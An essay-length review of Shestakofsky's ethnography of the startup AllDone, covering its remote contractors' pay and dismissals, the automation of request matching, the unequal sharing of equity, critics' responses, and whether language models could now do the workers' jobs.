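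Some agents did find satisfaction in the job. Two days after the 2012 shooting at a cinema in Aurora, Colorado, Shirley spoke to a woman whose son had survived the Columbine school shooting and who needed someone to talk to. Shirley told Shestakofsky that she loved ending a call knowing that people felt taken care of. He was her new boss, so she may have had reason to sound positive. But agents also gave sellers their direct extensions, against instructions, so that the sellers could reach them again, and some sellers began calling every week.

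Carol had brought "AllDone Love" over from the Philippines, including the wording of the documents for new hires. Tanya, the agent whom Carol later fired, noticed that AllDone's job page listed paid vacation, a retirement plan, and "love, inspiration and emoticons" from the remote teams among the perks for San Francisco staff. She wrote to Carol, "What does Las Vegas get?" She wrote "So much for love" at the end of an e-mail she sent to Carter and Shestakofsky after losing her job.

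Tanya also complained to the Internal Revenue Service that AllDone should have treated her as an employee, and the company's lawyer agreed with her. This came just as the Series B money arrived. Carol had always told new agents that $10 was what a small startup could afford and that better things would come with growth, so the agents now expected a raise. AllDone moved them to an outside payroll firm, which became their official employer, and paid them overtime it owed without telling them why. Carter then argued that the extra taxes and fees left no reason for a raise. Meanwhile, the San Francisco staff went wine tasting by party bus and got $500 each in cash.

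Shestakofsky pressed Carter for weeks to raise the agents' pay, without success. Shortly before Shestakofsky left, Carol broke down in tears in a meeting with his successor, Jennifer. Jennifer asked Carter for the raise that afternoon, and he agreed at once. The agents' pay rose from $10 to $12 an hour. For ten people working full time, the raise would cost about $41,600 a year, or a third of one percent of the new investment. A year later AllDone closed the Las Vegas team and gave its work to a new office near Salt Lake City.

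## What happened to the workers after the matching was automated

In 2013, nearly half of AllDone's 200 contractors in the Philippines worked on checking buyers' requests and matching them with sellers. AllDone now had the Series B money to hire engineers who could write software for both tasks. It also had a record of the workers' past decisions, including which requests they had rejected and which sellers they had picked.

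### Software trained on the workers' decisions

The engineers used machine learning, in which a program derives rules from examples, so they didn't have to write rules for spotting fake requests, such as one from "Mickey Mouse." One program used a request's text and other data about it to estimate how likely a human screener was to reject it. Another estimated which types of sellers the workers would have chosen for that kind of job in that place. The engineers kept adjusting the programs, which gradually handled more of the requests.

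Carter asked Ross, who led the matching team, to plan for losing a large part of it. The engineers had also drawn up plans to automate background checks and the apologies that AllDone sent to buyers who got no quotes. The site's users would take over the contractors' work of sorting sellers into categories, without pay. The founders asked executives at other startups whether they might "adopt" the matching team.

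AllDone did not lay off the workers who matched requests by hand. Training and testing the software took a long time, and the number of requests kept growing. If software handles half of the requests while the total doubles, people still have as many to match as before. By the time the software could do the whole job, AllDone had found other work for some of the team.

### Sellers who spelled out their phone numbers

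Some of this work came from the switch to coins, which made sellers pay even to ask a buyer for a missing detail. One attorney passed up 13 requests and complained that they lacked basic facts, such as whether the case was contested or involved children.

AllDone tried letting sellers ask questions for free before they quoted. Some used the questions to send a price or a phone number so they could reach the buyer without paying. AllDone published rules against this, with little effect. The engineers then wrote a filter that removed phone numbers and e-mail addresses, and sellers began spelling out the numbers, as in "seven seven zero". Sellers who had followed the rules sent furious complaints about the others to AllDone and to the buyers.

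In the end, a developer built a portal where people in the Philippines read every question and answer before AllDone passed it on. They worked around the clock, deleting or editing whatever broke the rules and correcting the spelling. Tests showed that free questions did not significantly reduce the number of paid quotes, so AllDone offered the questions across the site, and Rebecca, who led the screeners, recruited more people.

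This is Shestakofsky's best example of software creating work for people. Other new tasks were more ordinary. The contractors checked requests for private information before AllDone displayed them publicly, and rated 2,000 quotes to show managers where sellers needed help. They copied reviews from Yelp and sellers' own websites, opening a new buyer account for each one, presumably to make the reviews look as if AllDone's customers had written them. They also collected thousands of software engineers' résumés from LinkedIn to help AllDone hire more engineers.

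Some jobs were temporary by design. AllDone tested a feature meant to send quotes automatically to any buyer whose request matched a seller's preferences. At first, workers in the Philippines sent each quote by hand. When the results looked promising, the engineers wrote code to do it.

### Contractors per engineer

Shestakofsky kept in touch with his former colleagues and collected later staff numbers. The numbers are rounded and don't all refer to the same months, so the columns here are approximate.

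| | 2013 | About two years later | About three years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 8 | 50 | 100 |
| Contractors in the Philippines | 200 | 800 | 450 |
| Search-text writers among them | about 50 | 600 | about 300 |
| All other contractors there | about 150 | about 200 | about 150 |
| Contractors per engineer | 25 | 16 | 4.5 |

The first figure for the writers is from mid-2012. If it still roughly held a year later, about 550 of the 600 additional contractors wrote search texts, a job that existed before AllDone automated the matching. Software now generated part of each text, and the writers added enough human variation to meet the search engines' criteria. AllDone later cut about 300 jobs, half the team, because the writers' work seemed to help the site's search results less than before. Software apparently did not take over those jobs.

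The Philippine team outside the writing team stayed at roughly 150 to 200 people, even though automation had removed work that occupied nearly 100. AllDone must therefore have found about as much other work for people as it had automated. This supports Shestakofsky's argument up to a point, but the company was growing quickly, and some of that work would have come with growth anyway.

The number of contractors per engineer fell by more than four-fifths, to 4.5. That figure assumes AllDone still had 450 contractors in the Philippines when it reached 100 engineers at the end of 2016. If the team had shrunk further by then, the ratio was lower. With phone staff included, the number of support workers per engineer fell from about 26 to 7. Human work lasted at AllDone, as Shestakofsky says, but it made up a shrinking share of the company's work.

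The ratio is an imperfect measure of automation because it also reflects how much investor money AllDone spent on hiring engineers. Workers per request would be a better measure, but Shestakofsky doesn't give later request totals.

### "A sports team, not a family"

The relaxed pace in the Philippines ended under new managers. Jennifer, a former management consultant, took over Shestakofsky's job and soon ran all the remote teams. Bin, who had experience with outsourcing companies, replaced Veronica as head of the Philippine team. He set demanding performance targets and required division leaders to be online at fixed hours. He and Jennifer also made the work less tedious by letting workers move between divisions as they gained skills.

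Una, an assistant manager, had joined AllDone to have something to do at home. She told Shestakofsky that under the new standards she couldn't have gotten her own job. Veronica became "director of culture", was unhappy in the role, and left after Carter encouraged her to study for an MBA abroad at AllDone's expense. In speeches, Carter later presented her departure as a dream that AllDone had helped come true, leaving out that she had lost her position.

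The Las Vegas team fared worse. In early 2014 AllDone tried a second phone team near Salt Lake City. Executives thought workers there were better educated and expected Mormon culture to mean less "drama". Jennifer told the Las Vegas agents that the company didn't yet know which team would survive. Shestakofsky, who was visiting for a party, was sure that the company had already decided. Few of the agents were looking for other jobs. Carol told Carter in an e-mail that "people are not disposable".

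AllDone closed the team that August. Jennifer had asked Carol to spend a few weeks in Salt Lake City as an "Ambassador of AllDone Love". Carter had assured her she would always have a place at the company, but in the end she got severance that included training as a life coach.

AllDone staffed its new Salt Lake City team with a group that another startup was laying off. The team's leader, Ken, told visiting managers from the Philippines, "we're a sports team, not a family". AllDone gave the Salt Lake City staff better pay and benefits than the Las Vegas agents had received, and by 2017 it employed nearly 250 people there.

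As AllDone's engineers wrote more software, the phone staff had more changes to explain to sellers. AllDone had been sending each request to every eligible seller and accepting the first five quotes. In cities with hundreds of sellers, many couldn't answer in time. The engineers then wrote software that estimated who was likely to quote and contacted only as many sellers as it would take to get three quotes within 24 hours. Some sellers who had been getting more requests than they could answer, and had complained about it, now complained that they got too few. Brett, who led this work, was also preparing software to charge more for quotes on popular requests. He knew sellers would be upset and expected the phone team to deal with them.

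The phone team's growth supports Shestakofsky's argument more strongly than the writing team's growth does. AllDone had plenty of engineers by then, yet it still chose to employ many more people to talk to users, at higher pay. The original ten lost their jobs, however, even as the company expanded the work they had done.

### Who owned the gains

AllDone raised three more rounds of venture capital after the Series B, more than $250 million in all, and reached a valuation of over $1 billion. Penn Today gives a later figure of more than $3 billion. When Shestakofsky worked there, all 20 full-time employees in San Francisco held some equity. He told Penn Today that very few people elsewhere in the company did. He told Au more simply that the remote contractors, about nine in ten of the workforce, had no stock options.

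Including the workers in the company's gains would have taken little equity. If the 200 contractors in the Philippines had shared 1 percent of the company, each would have held $50,000 in shares at a valuation of $1 billion, ignoring dilution by later funding rounds. That is more than 15 years' pay at $2 an hour and 31 hours a week.

Some contractors had expected a share of the company's gains. Rodney, a Las Vegas agent, thought AllDone might become the next Google and make its receptionists millionaires. In Manila, after another large investment, team members asked Veronica what the money meant for them. They wanted employee benefits and an office where they could work when bad weather cut their power or internet. Even in San Francisco, the shares were very uneven, as staff discovered when some began selling their options.

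### Other ways to fund a startup

Shestakofsky ends his book with other ways to fund new technology. His example of private ownership is Craigslist, which charges for some listings and has rarely changed its site since 1995. A company like that has little need for a phone team to explain changes. He concedes that Craigslist started before today's tech giants could copy or buy every promising rival.

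He also describes Amara, a nonprofit captioning service that pays experienced American workers up to $15 an hour, and Up & Go, a cooperative whose members clean houses in New York. Up & Go pays 95 percent of its revenue to the cleaners, who average $22.25 an hour, about $5 more than is usual locally. But cooperatives often struggle to raise startup money and then to attract customers from large competitors.

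Several of his proposals would make venture capital less profitable or attach conditions to public support:

- Congress could tax "carried interest", the fund managers' share of the profits, as income instead of at the lower rate for capital gains. In an interview with University of California Press, he also proposed ending a tax exclusion for shares in small companies.
- Governments that give startups grants or loans could require them to cap prices or share profits, and cities that support new companies could take shares in them.
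- Labor unions could run venture funds of their own. Those in Quebec already do, and they invest only in startups that pass an assessment of working conditions.

Other proposals deal with contractors directly. Shestakofsky favors enforcing the law against companies that misclassify employees, and making companies disclose who works for them through contractors. Enforcement would have helped Tanya and the other Las Vegas agents but done little for people in the Philippines, whom American employment law doesn't cover. Disclosure would have made the people in the Philippines visible without raising their pay.

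Shestakofsky also thinks companies can treat such workers better without changing how the companies are funded. AllDone paid about $2 an hour, roughly what people earned for similar work on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where employers post small tasks for anonymous workers. But AllDone also offered steady jobs and managers who knew the workers' names.

AllDone gave shares to a few contractors, so venture funding didn't prevent it from doing so. The law could require companies to give contractors shares, or founders could choose to, without replacing the whole system of finance. Shestakofsky's broader proposals make more sense as a response to the constant pressure for growth, which would remain even if more workers held shares.

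There is a good case for paying AllDone's investors well, but it doesn't explain why the contractors should have received so little. The investors took a large risk. If AllDone had failed, as most startups do, they would have lost their money while the contractors kept their wages. A bank is unlikely to lend millions to a company with no profits and little to seize if it defaults, and even Up & Go needed a nonprofit's help to get started. AllDone also created hundreds of jobs, and some venture fund profits go to pension savers. But the Las Vegas agents took a risk too, by accepting low pay in the hope of a raise later.

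### How far one company can stand for others

Schneider admires the book but points out that it has relatively little about AllDone's sellers, which matters because they far outnumbered its workers. Shestakofsky had acknowledged the gap in 2018. He thought, from his contact with sellers, that the site made it easier for newcomers to enter local trades and pushed prices down. That would hurt established businesses, but it might open opportunities for women and people of color. He hadn't studied this systematically, so in the book he can't weigh the harm to AllDone's workers against the site's effects on everyone else.

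Schneider also wants to know how widespread the pressures of venture capital are and how they vary. Shestakofsky gave part of an answer in his 2018 conclusions, where he expected large companies in stable markets to rearrange their people and software less often than startups, and possibly to automate more. If he was right, AllDone is an unusually likely place to find lasting human work, and its example may not apply to the established companies where most people have jobs.

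In another review, *The Future of Work Under Platform Capitalism*, Vertesi (2025) discusses the book alongside Hatim Rahman's study of a freelancing platform and Karen Levy's of truck drivers. She argues that researchers' theories depend on the position they observe from. Rahman worked among the freelancers and could only speculate about the platform's algorithm, while Shestakofsky was at the center of AllDone and could see how much investors mattered.

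Vertesi also says that Rahman's platform keeps changing its rules to satisfy investors, not to control its workers. That may be true, but AllDone can't be used as evidence for it. Studying a company from the center can also mislead, because a researcher who spends every week with executives seeking money may come to see funding behind everything.

### The same jobs in 2026

Shestakofsky's observations are now more than 13 years old. Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text, can now do much of the work AllDone hired people in the Philippines to do. A search text took a worker eight or nine minutes, which at $2 an hour cost AllDone a little under 30 cents. A language model can produce one in seconds for a small fraction of that. It can also find the business reporter on a newspaper's website, whatever the layout, and recognize "seven seven zero" as the start of a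 phone number.

These models weaken two of his reasons for using people. Software can now handle much of what counted as tacit knowledge in 2012. Programming also takes much less work, so engineers have less reason to give people a task that code could do. Today Bill could have a model write the Yelp import he had wanted to avoid, and throw the code away if the test failed.

The phone team's work seems harder to automate. In May 2024, the reporter Au asked Shestakofsky whether automation would eliminate customer support agents, and he said he didn't think so. Many of AllDone's sellers were older people who were good at their trade but not at using websites, and they needed someone to teach them. Others were angry about a change and wanted someone to listen. He thought an automated system would be no help with that.

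He was right about AllDone's automated systems, which sent standard e-mails. But language models are good at patient explanation, and Ted's call was mostly explanation. The call also cost AllDone more in wages than the quote was worth. A company can gain more from automating calls like that than from automating $2-an-hour matching.

Shestakofsky's explanation of why the work keeps coming back is more convincing. A company under pressure to grow will keep changing its product, and some users will misunderstand the changes, resent them or find ways around them. In 2013 the consequences nearly always had to be handled by people, but his argument doesn't show that this must be so. The coin calls are the hardest test of whether software could do the work, and we can't tell from AllDone's few automated e-mails how angry sellers would have responded to a machine that could talk.
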